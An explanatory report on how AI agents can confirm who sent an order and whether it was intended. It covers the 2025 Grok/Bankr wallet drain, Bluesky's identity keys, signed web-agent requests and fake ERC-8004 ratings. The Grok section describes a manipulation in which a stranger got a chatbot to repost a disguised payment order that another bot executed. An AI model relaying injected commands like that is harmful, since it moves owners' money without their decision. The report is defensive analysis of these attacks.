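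Grok got its wallet in March 2025 without anyone at xAI asking for one. A user asked Grok about tokens on Base, and its answer led Bankr to create the wallet and launch a token called DebtReliefBot (DRB). In under two weeks, 96,000 people traded it. Grok's replies led to more launches, 17 in all according to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). Bankr's developers stopped their bot from responding to Grok, but the wallet remained. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, says no one at xAI administered the wallet.

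### Handle or account ID

Neither Bankr's help page on transfers nor its statement after the theft specifies whether a wallet belongs to a handle or to an account ID. The help page also doesn't explain what happens after a rename, sale or takeover. Bankr and Privy both write of the user's "account", which suggests the ID, but OpenClaw's developers had IDs available too and still matched names. The choice would matter as follows:

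| Event on X | If Bankr stored the handle | If Bankr stored the account ID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user changes handle | The user loses the wallet | The user keeps the wallet |
| A stranger claims the old handle | The stranger gets the wallet | The stranger gets a new, empty wallet |
| Someone buys or steals the account | The new controller gets the wallet | The new controller gets the wallet |

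The last row may be less clear-cut. Bankless' *Getting Started with Bankr Terminal* advises users who log in with X to set a recovery email. If that email gives access without the X account, an owner who lost the account could still reach the wallet and empty it before the thief did. Someone who sold the account could also empty the wallet before the buyer did.

Linking wallets to account IDs wouldn't protect a payer who names the recipient by handle. According to Bankr's *How Do I Send Crypto to Someone?*, users can send money to an X handle, and Bankr looks up the wallet linked to it. Bankr does the same with Farcaster and Telegram names. Suppose the paying company from the first example had told Bankr every month to send $400 to @supplier. In April, Bankr would have looked up the handle and found the stranger's wallet, if he had one. The company would do better to confirm the supplier's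 wallet address once and pay to that, because the address doesn't change when the handle does.

### The order of 4 May

The outsider got Grok to restate a disguised payment order as a public reply addressed to Bankr. Bankr then sent three billion DRB from Grok's wallet to the outsider's. He moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes.

Estimates of the loss vary, which is unsurprising for a small token whose price moves quickly. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in one place and, in another, $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives $200,000.

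An earlier version of Bankr's agent guarded against this by ignoring Grok's replies, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stricter rule, but it covers only Grok. Another chatbot that answers strangers and has a Bankr wallet could still be open to the same trick unless its operator turns off orders from X replies.

According to the reports, someone also sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership token before the theft, and this allowed the wallet to make larger transfers, or more kinds of transfer. This seems to conflict with HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's own documentation, which describes the original Club tokens as souvenirs that don't grant membership. Bankr may have changed the rule after the theft, or the reports may be wrong about what the token did. If the token did unlock transfers, a stranger expanded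 the wallet's permissions without asking anyone who ran the account.

0xDeployer reported that about 80% of the money came back. The rest was worth between $30,000 and $40,000 on the estimates above, and CryptoSlate mentions reports that it was an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group involved with the token, called it theft and said the outsider offered to return the 80% only after its members had found out who he was. A more careful thief might have kept everything, because no bank or card company can reverse a blockchain transfer.

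Another incident later in May affected 14 Bankr wallets. Without an established cause, it's no evidence that the same trick worked twice.

### The right account without a decision behind it

On 4 May, Bankr paid out money that nobody at xAI had decided to pay, even though NIST's three questions all had satisfactory answers. The order came from the same account as before, the account was Grok's, and Bankr's rules let that account spend from its own wallet. A stored account ID would have matched, and a check for recent changes of control would have found none.

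The missing question is whether the account's holder intended this particular payment. A post is fairly good evidence of that when a person writes it, since few people order a transfer by accident, but very weak evidence when a chatbot does, because strangers largely determine what a chatbot says. They can ask it to translate, summarise or repeat almost anything, and a correct reply can read as a payment order even if the account's holder never decided to pay anyone. Identifying Grok's account with perfect accuracy therefore provides almost no evidence of what xAI wants.

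One could argue that Grok should have refused. Bankr's *Twitter Agent Skill*, a set of instructions for people who run AI agents on X, takes this approach. It forbids agents to mention @bankrbot unless a human has approved that draft, because a mention from an account with a wallet can move money. It also holds back any draft that contains a wallet address or reads like a transfer order. The instructions predate the theft, so Bankr knew about the danger.

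The rule makes sense for someone who has deliberately connected an agent to a wallet. It would have helped xAI less, because xAI had never asked for a wallet. A chatbot's developer also can't keep track of every bot that treats some phrase as a command, since anyone can build a new one. Bankr could check more easily, because it knew it was about to move money and which account had asked.

Asking for confirmation might not have helped. If Bankr had replied "Are you sure?" under the post, Grok would probably have answered, and the outsider could have tried to get a yes out of it in the same way. Bankr needed to ask somebody responsible for the wallet through a channel that strangers couldn't write to, but there was no such person for Grok's wallet.

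### Two hijacked accounts that moved markets

People and trading programs have also acted on posts from accounts that really had been hijacked. On 23 April 2013, the Associated Press account on Twitter falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 145 points, or 1%, within a few minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost around $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within minutes of the denials, though people who had sold at the bottom lost money.

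A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Associated Press said its staff had received phishing emails shortly before the attack. Twitter didn't yet offer two-factor authentication.

On 9 January 2024, the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. According to the US Department of Justice, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC disowned the post. Bitcoin was trading at around $46,000, so these were moves of roughly 2% and 4%. Attackers had got a phone company to move the account's phone number to their own SIM card, which let them reset the password. The SEC later said its staff had asked X to turn off two-factor authentication six months earlier, because they were having trouble logging in, and had not turned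 it back on.

An agent that judged the post by its plausibility would have believed it, and with some reason, since the SEC approved the funds the next day. But the post was false on 9 January because the commissioners hadn't yet voted.

Nobody has established how much of either move came from automated trading. By industry estimates, high-speed trading firms handled about half of US share trading around 2013, but that figure describes ordinary trading, not those few minutes. The drop was so fast that programs probably did much of the selling. Many such programs react to prices, not news, so they may have copied the first sellers without processing the post.

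These cases differ from Grok's in who controlled the account. A reader deciding whether to act has a similar remedy, because both organisations had a second channel. The Associated Press sends its stories to subscribers over its own wire service, which never carried the false one, and the SEC publishes its orders on its website. A trading program that waited for either would have ignored the false post. It would also have reacted late to every true one, which can wipe out the profit from fast trading, but an agent that pays invoices loses very little by waiting ten minutes.

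### Limits on amounts

Bankr now limits every wallet by default to $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, however the order arrives, according to its *Protecting Your Account*. Either limit would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet, which was at least 300 times the limit. An outsider who stayed within the limits would have needed 300 days to take $150,000.

Bankr probably added the limits after the theft. A copy of its instructions for agents from just before 4 May doesn't list them among its safety measures. It does list read-only access and restrictions on which internet addresses may connect, but these apply to API keys, which programs use to contact Bankr directly, so they wouldn't have affected an order posted on X.

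The limits are on by default, which matters because Grok's wallet had no administrator to switch them on. There was also nobody who would have turned on the setting that stops Bankr from acting on X replies, or the list of permitted recipients, which is off until a user turns it on.

If a limit is on, Bankr rejects transactions in any token it can't find a price for. Otherwise an attacker could get around a dollar limit by choosing a token with no reliable price. This also means that some legitimate transfers of obscure tokens will fail.

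The limits offer little protection if an attacker can raise them. Bankr requires the user to log in to its website to change them, and an API key isn't enough. But users can log in with their X accounts, so someone who had taken over an X account might be able to raise the limit and then send himself the money. A misread post can't raise the limit, so the limits probably protect better against what happened to Grok than against a takeover. Binance's *Security settings* describes a stricter separation, in which the agent can report its daily limit but the user has to change it in a different app.

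Limits also obstruct legitimate payments. With Bankr's defaults, a company that owes a supplier $2,000 has to spread the payment over four days or raise the limit, which leaves the wallet exposed until someone lowers the limit again. MetaMask uses a compromise for its own wallets. Under its *Outflow policy*, a payment that would exceed the 24-hour limit needs two-factor approval.

A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the transfer to the outsider, whatever the amount. On Bankr, a new entry can't receive money for 24 hours by default, though users can set the delay anywhere from none to a week. The default delay gives the owner a day to notice an unauthorized entry. But a new supplier also has to wait a day for its first payment, and users can no longer send money on impulse to someone they meet on X, which is much of Bankr's appeal. MetaMask's *Trading modes* includes a "Beast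 Mode" that drops the recipient list and the 24-hour limit for users who want fewer interruptions, so the company evidently expects some people to refuse the inconvenience.

### Confirmation on a second channel

Bankr's bot can send money without asking, although according to Bankr's help page it "always asks for confirmation before sending". No confirmation stopped the transfer of 4 May, and Bankr warns in its instructions for agents that raw transactions, which a program submits ready-made, go through without a prompt. Users can also tell the bot never to ask for confirmation of trades under $50. If it applied that preference to transfers, an attacker could take $490 a day in ten payments of $49 without triggering a prompt or the daily limit.

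Bankr also stores this preference in a weak place. According to HivemindOS's copy of the documentation, the agent saves such instructions in its own memory files and applies them wherever the user contacts it. An outsider who could make an account post a payment order might also be able to make it post "never ask me to confirm". As with Ash's instruction files, the rule would be safer where the agent can't change it, alongside the spending limits.

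The confirmation should also go through a separate channel. In the *Twitter Agent Skill*, Bankr sends risky drafts to the owner's Telegram account and waits for approval there. If someone with such an account had owned Grok's wallet, they would have seen the order to send three billion DRB to an unknown address and could have refused it.

If an agent makes 200 payments a day and the owner takes 30 seconds to confirm each one, the owner spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading the requests long before the last one. Asking only about new recipients and unusually large sums might reduce the 200 requests to five, which would take two and a half minutes. A payment that needs approval at 3am will still have to wait until someone wakes up.

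### A signature on the specific transaction

The transfer from Grok's wallet carried a valid digital signature, as every blockchain payment does. The signature showed that the wallet's key had been used, but the software used the key automatically once Bankr had accepted the order, so the signature added no evidence of intent beyond what the post provided.

A signature is better evidence if the holder makes it with a key that the agent can't use. The agent prepares the transaction, and a separate device shows the holder the recipient, token and amount. If the holder approves, the device signs exactly those details, along with a single-use number that prevents replay. CryptoSlate similarly recommends that the assistant draft a transaction and a different part of the wallet approve it.

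This is the slowest remedy, because the holder needs the device at hand for every payment. It would rule out the scheduled purchases that Bankr advertises as running while the user sleeps. With signed payment mandates, the user approves a set of limits in advance instead of approving each payment, which recovers some of that speed.

The holder also has to understand what the device shows. Few people can recognize a supplier's wallet address by sight. If the device shows "@supplier" instead, the holder may approve a $2,000 payment to a stranger who claimed that handle in April, and the signature will prove only that the company meant to pay its supplier.

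## Bluesky's AT Protocol: usernames that point to keys

A company that approves a payment to "@supplier" needs to know who holds that username now and whether someone else held it when the company first did business with "@supplier". On X, the company has to trust the platform for this information. On the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky, anyone can check. Every account has a permanent decentralized identifier (DID), and for nearly all accounts a public record lists all current and past keys and usernames.

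### From a username to a key

A handle on Bluesky is an internet domain name. New users get one under Bluesky's own domain, such as alice.bsky.social, but anyone who owns a domain can use that instead. Suppose the supplier's handle is supplier.example, an ending that real domains can't have. AT Protocol's *Handle* and AT Protocol's *DID* set out how an agent gets from there to a key:

1. The agent looks up supplier.example in the domain name system, where the supplier has published a line of text containing its DID. The supplier could also put the DID in a file at a fixed place on its website.
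2. The agent fetches the DID document, a short file about that account. For most accounts it comes from a central directory.
3. The document gives the account's handle, the public key for checking its posts and the address of the server that hosts its data.
4. The agent confirms that the handle in the document is supplier.example. If it isn't, the agent should treat the handle as invalid.

The agent needs step 4 because anyone can fake half of the link. The owner of any domain can point it at someone else's DID, which attaches a misleading name to the supplier's account. Anyone can also create a DID document that names supplier.example, because the directory doesn't check handles, according to the *did:plc Method Specification* (2025). Only someone who controls both the domain and the account can make the domain and the DID document point to each other.

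If they don't agree, Bluesky labels the account "Invalid Handle", but the account still works. Suder (2026) explains in *ATProto in Practice #1* that the usual cause is a network fault or an accidental deletion, but that the owner may also have abandoned the account.

The lookup in step 1 is the easiest part to tamper with. The protocol doesn't require DNSSEC, an extension that adds signatures to domain records, so an attacker who can interfere with the agent's network connection might direct the agent to his own DID. AT Protocol's developers suggest running lookups from several regions, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

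### A handle that moves to a stranger

In March, the company's agent looks up supplier.example, pays its first invoice and saves the DID, here shortened to did:plc:aaaa. In April the supplier rebrands, changes its handle to newname.example and lets the old domain lapse. In June a stranger registers the old domain, opens an account with the identifier did:plc:bbbb and sends an invoice.

| What the agent looks up | March | June |
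| --- | --- | --- |
| DID behind supplier.example | did:plc:aaaa | did:plc:bbbb |
| Does that DID's document name supplier.example? | Yes | Yes |
| Handle in the document of did:plc:aaaa | supplier.example | newname.example |
| Key for checking posts by did:plc:aaaa | Key 1 | Key 1 |

The stranger passes the two-way check in June because he controls both the domain and the account. An agent that saved only the handle would pay him. An agent that saved the DID would see that the handle now leads to a different account, and could look up did:plc:aaaa to find the supplier under its new name.

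An agent that saved the handle and the date, but not the DID, could still detect the stranger. The directory permanently keeps every version of a document and the time it accepted each one. The history of did:plc:bbbb would show that in March the account either didn't exist or had another handle. The stranger could avoid detection only if he had put supplier.example in his document months before he got the domain.

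This history reduces users' privacy. Nobody can erase it, even by deactivating the account, so a person who once used their real name as a handle can't later make the account anonymous.

A few hundred accounts use another type of identifier, did:web, which contains a domain name and has no public history. If the owner loses the domain, the protocol offers no way to recover the identity. The domain's next owner can publish new keys under the same DID, so saving the DID doesn't protect an agent. The agent should treat a did:web identifier as cautiously as a handle.

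### Signing keys, rotation keys and the 72-hour window

The most common type of identifier is did:plc, where "plc" stands for Public Ledger of Credentials. Each did:plc account has two kinds of keys. The server that hosts the account uses a *signing key* to sign posts and other data. One to five *rotation keys* authorise changes to the DID document, including replacing the signing key. A thief who copies the signing key can forge posts until someone replaces it, and a thief who has a rotation key could take over the whole identity.

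The last part of the DID is a hash, cut to 24 characters, of the first version of the account's record, which lists the original rotation keys. Each later version includes a hash of the previous version and a signature from one of the rotation keys listed in it. An agent can therefore start from a saved DID and check every change up to the present, and the directory can't slip in a change that no keyholder signed.

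Rotation keys are ranked, and the holder of a higher-ranking key can cancel a change made with a lower-ranking one within 72 hours. Suppose the supplier holds the first key and its hosting company the second. A thief steals the hosting company's key and, at noon on Monday, points the account at his own server. The supplier has until noon on Thursday to sign a new version that continues from the last good one. If it does, the directory discards the thief's change and everything he built on it. The supplier has the same 72 hours to act if the thief deactivates the account.

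The window doesn't help if the thief has the highest-ranking key or if nobody notices the theft within three days. Meta took 44 days to notice the Instagram takeovers.

### Who holds the keys

Most users never see a rotation key. By default, the hosting server holds the only one, according to AT Protocol's guide to account recovery. The PLC Organization (2026), a new body preparing to run the directory, defends this by saying that looking after keys has "very sharp UX edges", meaning that ordinary users easily get it wrong. If the host has the key, someone who loses their phone can get back in by resetting their password by email.

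So a typical Bluesky identity is about as safe as its owner's password and email account. A thief who gets in through a password reset can post under the owner's handle and DID, and the server will sign the thief's posts with the account's usual key. The agent would see no change, just as with the hijacked Instagram accounts.

A user who wants more protection can generate a key pair, store the private key in a password manager and register the public key with higher priority than the host's. The user can then move the account even if the host shuts down or refuses to cooperate. Registering the key takes the account password and a code sent by email. A thief who had both could register his own key with top priority. The host could try to remove it, but the thief could cancel each attempt within 72 hours. The rules allow this attack, though no source reports one.

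According to AT Protocol's guide, most users don't need their own key. That's sensible advice for someone who posts holiday pictures, but a supplier that receives payments through its account has more to lose, so it has more reason to take the trouble of managing its own key.

### The directory and who runs it

Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds*, a third-party count, found 115.2 million identities in the directory on 7 September 2026. About 43.5 million of these belonged to spam hosts and other junk. Bluesky hosted an estimated 69.5 million, and the largest independent host had about 42,000. The PLC Organization gives a lower total, over 40 million accounts, but may count differently.

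The directory contains junk entries because it accepts any correctly formed entry without a login. Agent IO's *Risks of DID:PLC* (2026), an essay by a software developer, counted more than 17 million entries creating accounts on one nonexistent server. Anyone can create a DID for free, so having one is not evidence of good faith.

Bluesky built the directory and has long run it. In September 2025, Bluesky's *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025) announced that a Swiss association would take over. That autumn, Bluesky's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025) still described the company as owner and operator. A year after the announcement, the association had a bank account, a legal statute and five board members, but taking over the directory was still its "next major step". One board member works for Bluesky, another has a small investment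 in it, and Bluesky paid the start-up costs.

*When the Communities Showed Up* (2026), notes from a developers' conference, calls the association a first step towards separating the directory from Bluesky but expresses doubt that it fully solves the problem. The notes were written before the board was named, though the delay since then supports that doubt.

A dishonest directory operator can't forge a change, because it doesn't have the rotation keys. But according to the specification, it could refuse valid changes, withhold information or, when two versions conflict, present the wrong one as current. Presenting the wrong version could hurt an agent, because after a theft the directory could keep showing the thief's version even though the owner had cancelled it in time. Outsiders who keep their own copies of the record could notice, and AT Protocol (2026) reports that new software made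 live copies easier to run early in the year. Before making a large payment, an agent could compare the directory's answer with one of these copies.

Agent IO finds it "ironic and inconsistent" to have a central authority for a distributed identity, and proposes several directories that sign a receipt for each change they accept. More worryingly, the essay also finds that two rotation keys appear far more often than any others in the records, and that Bluesky seems to use them for all its new users. Anyone who stole them could redirect tens of millions of accounts. The author, who claims no special expertise in security, inferred this from public records and couldn't see how Bluesky guards the keys, so they may be very well protected.

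The directory's planned move to Switzerland would put it under new management but leave these two keys with Bluesky. An agent therefore has to trust both the directory and the host that holds an account's keys, and for most accounts the host's keys are the bigger risk. The agent can see from the record whether a supplier has registered its own higher-ranking key.

### How other systems treat a changed key

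Administrators use the program SSH to log in to remote computers. At the first connection, SSH shows the user a fingerprint of the server's public key and stores the key if the user accepts it. This is called *trust on first use*. If the server later presents a different key, SSH warns of a possible attack and normally refuses to connect.

The same warning appears whether the key changed because of an attack or an honest replacement. In March 2023, GitHub replaced one of its SSH keys because the private half had briefly appeared in a public repository. Programmers who had the old key on file got the warning, and automated jobs failed. GitHub published the new key's fingerprint on its website so that users could compare it. Anyone who deleted the old key and accepted the next one offered without checking it would also have accepted an attacker's key.

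Trust on first use suits agents fairly well, because software can store thousands of keys and compare them exactly. It fails if the agent's first contact is with an impostor, because the agent then stores the impostor's key and later mistakes the real supplier for an attacker.

The messaging app Signal shows each pair of users a 60-digit *safety number* derived from both their keys, which they can compare in person. When a contact's key changes, Signal shows an alert but doesn't interrupt the conversation unless the user had marked that contact as verified. It then requires the user's approval before sending the next message. This is a reasonable compromise for chatting, since most of these alerts are harmless. It would be a poor rule for payments, because an agent has even less reason to pay a contact with a new key if nobody ever verified the old one.

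In both systems, each user has to spot the change alone. With *key transparency*, which WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use, the provider publishes a shared log of users' keys that it can't quietly rewrite. Each user's phone can check that the log contains the right key for its owner, and auditors can check that the provider only adds to the log. A provider could still hand out a false key, but doing so would leave evidence. The owner's phone has to check for that evidence, so the false key may do damage before it is detected.

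The PLC directory's public record works in a similar way, except that the directory doesn't sign its entries. If the directory gave one agent a false version of the record, that agent couldn't later prove where it came from. The receipts that Agent IO proposes would fix this.

### When a counterparty's key changes

An agent that stopped dealing with a supplier every time the supplier's record changed would stop far too often. Agent IO's record shows that Bluesky once moved the account to another server and replaced its signing key without the owner doing anything. In late November 2026, Newbold (2026) wrote in *PLC Directory and Rate-Limits* that many hosts would add a new type of key to their users' records the following week, for a feature called spaces. An agent that treated any new key as a warning sign would have suspected a large part of the network at once.

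It makes more sense to respond according to what changed:

| Change | Likely innocent cause | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handle | A rebrand | Continue, and show the user the new name |
| Extra key for another purpose | A new feature | Continue |
| Signing key or host | The host moved the account | Keep talking, but hold payments for 72 hours |
| Rotation keys | The owner added a recovery key | Hold payments and do an out-of-band check |
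| The DID itself | The owner lost every key | Treat as a stranger until an out-of-band check succeeds |

The agent has to read the directory's history to apply this, because the DID document doesn't list rotation keys. The history also shows which key authorised the change. A change made with the supplier's own key probably came from the supplier or from someone who had stolen that key. A change made with the host's key could also have come from someone who broke into the host or stole a password.

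The 72-hour hold gives a higher-ranking keyholder time to cancel a hostile change. When it ends, the agent should fetch the record again, since the change may have been cancelled. If the host holds the only rotation key, a change that is still in place after three days offers only weak reassurance, because nobody else could have cancelled it. The agent should still confirm a large invoice through a separate channel.

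A message signed with the new key is no reason to accept that key, since an impostor could sign a message with their own key too. A signature from the old key is better evidence, though anyone who has stolen the old key can also produce one. After accepting a new key, the agent should keep the old one on file so that its operator can later work out which payments came before the change.

### Signed requests from web agents

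Websites have the same problem with visiting agents. Each web request includes a line of text called the user agent, which normally names the browser or bot that sent it. Any program can put any name there, so it's no better evidence of identity than a display name on Discord.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visitors were attackers trying out stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The figures come from the security company Cequence, and the original study is probably its report with the accounting firm KPMG, which Cequence advertises as being about bots that "masquerade as legitimate agents".

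The fake visits totaled about one and a half times the real agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. But they all hit one marketplace, so this doesn't mean that most agents on the web are fake. Another security company, DataDome, counted 16.4 million false requests under the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million under a name that ChatGPT uses, according to IT Brief. Perplexity's bot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of requests using its name. HUMAN Security's *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic* instead calls the false share of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity requests "significant". All three companies sell protection against bots.

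Web Bot Auth, which the web infrastructure company Cloudflare helped to develop, replaces the name with a signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own domain.
2. The agent adds that domain to each request, with a signature that covers the name of the website it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.

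OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in this way. An attacker can copy the domain name into his own request but can't produce the signature. A signature copied from a genuine request won't work on another website or after it expires. To prevent reuse on the same website before then, the agent can include a single-use value, and the website can refuse any value it has already received.

The marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 visits if the real agent always signed its requests and the marketplace knew this. But the attackers could then have dropped the agent's name and posed as an ordinary browser. Signatures would have protected the agent's reputation, and any privileges the marketplace gave it, better than they would have protected the sign-in page. Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do, because a visitor that only tries to sign in and always fails is an attacker,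 whatever name it uses.

Few legitimate agents identify themselves in a way that websites can check. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs in the third quarter of 2026 included no verified identity. A website that turned away every agent without a verified identity today would therefore lose nearly all the legitimate ones. One real agent in Cequence's data presented itself as a desktop browser while it signed in to a phone company's website, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. It was identifiable because nearly all its traffic switched to a new browser version within about 48 hours, while human customers took two weeks to switch.

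A valid signature identifies an agent's operator but not the person instructing it. A thief can ask a genuine shopping agent to spend someone else's money, and the agent will sign the request correctly, much as the order Bankr received came from the genuine Grok account. Web Bot Auth also relies on domains, so if an operator's domain lapses, the next owner can publish new keys there.

### Stolen, shared and outdated keys

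Attackers search for private keys. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes an attacker who posed as 32 AI bots to look for exposed credentials. According to *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026), the targets included private keys that website owners had left where anyone could download them. Someone who found an agent operator's key this way could sign as the agent instead of just copying its name.

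A user who loses their only rotation key can never change the record again. Sharing a key as a backup reduces this risk, but then either person can act as the other, and the public record may reveal that they are connected. An owner can also sell an identity, and such sales become routine when identities are tokens. The agent can see the sale in the history if the seller changes the rotation keys to the buyer's, but not if the seller just hands over the private key. A DID also doesn't establish its holder's real-world identity, though an issuer can tie a credential to the DID.

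Even well-guarded keys eventually need replacing, because people can find weaknesses in the mathematics behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies said they would switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

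It isn't known whether the weaknesses affect Bluesky accounts. The directory accepts only two types of rotation key, both based on elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break both. Before accounts could replace these keys, the directory would have to accept a new type. It might also have to raise its limit of 7,500 bytes per change, because five public keys and one signature take up 8,980 bytes in the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new standards.

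Each account would then need a change signed with an old key before attackers can forge such signatures. After that, a forged change looks the same as a real one, and agents would have to rely on the directory's timestamps to tell which changes were made before forgery became possible.

Bluesky's control of so many keys helps here, because the company could update tens of millions of accounts without asking their owners to do anything. The directory's new limits, which Newbold announced in November, let one host submit an update for each of many accounts. Users who removed their host's keys to be independent of it would have to make the change themselves. An agent dealing with one of these users should check well before any deadline whether the new key has appeared. If it hasn't, the agent should ask the owner about it while the owner can still use the old key to prove the answer is theirs.

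## ERC-8004: reputation attached to an identity that can be sold

A Bluesky user can sell an identity by handing over its private key, though the system wasn't built for that. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for AI agents, supports such sales by design. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. Customers' ratings of the agent stay with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation that someone else earned.

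### The three registries

Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs, called smart contracts, and an ERC is a proposed standard for such programs. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and assess each other without having dealt with each other before. The standard has three parts:

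- The *identity registry* issues one token for each agent. The token's number, combined with the blockchain and the registry's address, is the agent's permanent ID. It leads to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores feedback. A customer submits a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment.
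- The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and loses a deposit if their report is false.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) identified each agent by a number linked to a web domain and a blockchain address, and mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible later addition. According to *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), documentation from the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode, the designers later rejected non-transferable tokens because agents change hands for legitimate reasons, such as when one company buys another.

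### What a buyer gets

Each agent has two blockchain addresses. The *owner's address* holds the token, and whoever controls that address can sell the agent, change its registration file or choose its agent wallet. The running agent uses the *agent wallet* to sign messages and receive payments. Because the two are separate, an owner can keep the more valuable owner's key offline and replace the agent wallet if someone steals its key.

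| Data | After a transfer |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's ID | Stays the same |
| Owner's address | Changes to the buyer's |
| Agent wallet | Empty until the buyer authorises a new one |
| Feedback and validation records | Stay with the token |
| Registration file | Stays until the buyer changes it |
| Other on-chain entries | Apparently stay until the buyer changes them |

An earlier revision of the standard, published by Ethereum, treated the wallet as an optional entry and had no rule for clearing it. The contract now clears it automatically, so a buyer doesn't accidentally leave the previous operator able to sign for the agent. The other on-chain entries can include a public key, and if a buyer forgot to replace it, anyone who checked signatures against that key would keep accepting messages from the seller.

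Clearing the wallet doesn't protect customers from the buyer. Suppose agent number 4120 has 300 good ratings for translation work. Its owner sells the token on Monday, and the buyer authorises his own wallet on Tuesday. On Wednesday, a company's agent looks up number 4120, finds the 300 ratings and a valid wallet, and pays $1,000 in advance. The ID is correct, the wallet's signatures are valid and the ratings are genuine, but the ratings were earned under the previous owner and the money goes to the new one.

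Quicknode recommends basing trust on an agent's reputation and validation record, not on its identity alone. That doesn't help after a sale, because the buyer has bought that record. Quicknode's more useful suggestion is to check the blockchain, which permanently records every transfer, change of wallet and change of registration file. The company's agent could have seen Monday's sale there if it had looked.

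As on Bluesky, a sale doesn't appear in the public record if the owner hands over the private key. The contract also doesn't clear the wallet, because the token wasn't transferred.

### Registrations and fake feedback

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record up to 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. They found 173,473 registered agents but no working validation registry.

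| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of feedback from suspected fake reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
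| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets with the same original funder. A shared funder suggests fake reviews but doesn't prove them, because a crypto exchange or a platform that pays newcomers' fees can also fund many unrelated people. But some groups are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

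Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspect feedback raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BSC. Some of it may have been automated scoring not intended as fraud, but it would still mislead an agent that took it for the opinions of independent customers.

The contract forbids an agent's owner and authorised operators to rate it, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Reviewers also don't have to show that they used the agent. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

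The contract's own summary function takes the plain average of the scores, and a score can be any number up to 10^38, positive or negative. An attacker who wants to move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t* needs only one record with the value

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

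The earlier revision would have prevented this because it limited scores to between 0 and 100. It also required the agent to authorise each customer before they could leave feedback. This would have kept out hostile strangers, but the agent could have refused to authorise unhappy customers, and its owner could still have authorised fake customers of his own.

Limiting the scores makes manipulation slower, but it is still cheap. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, ten more ratings of 100 raise the average to 90 and cost less than three cents in total on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that on each blockchain, the median agent needed only one top rating to pass 90.

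So far there has been little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70. That figure excludes payments through shared wallets and escrow, so the true median may be higher. The study shows that the scores are unreliable, but not that anyone has lost money by trusting them.

### Why one party can pose as many

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many identities to gain influence. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that large open systems can't prevent this unless a trusted authority certifies identities.

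One defence is to make each newcomer do something that takes resources, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But someone with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. If the system tests newcomers one after another, even a weak computer can create any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.

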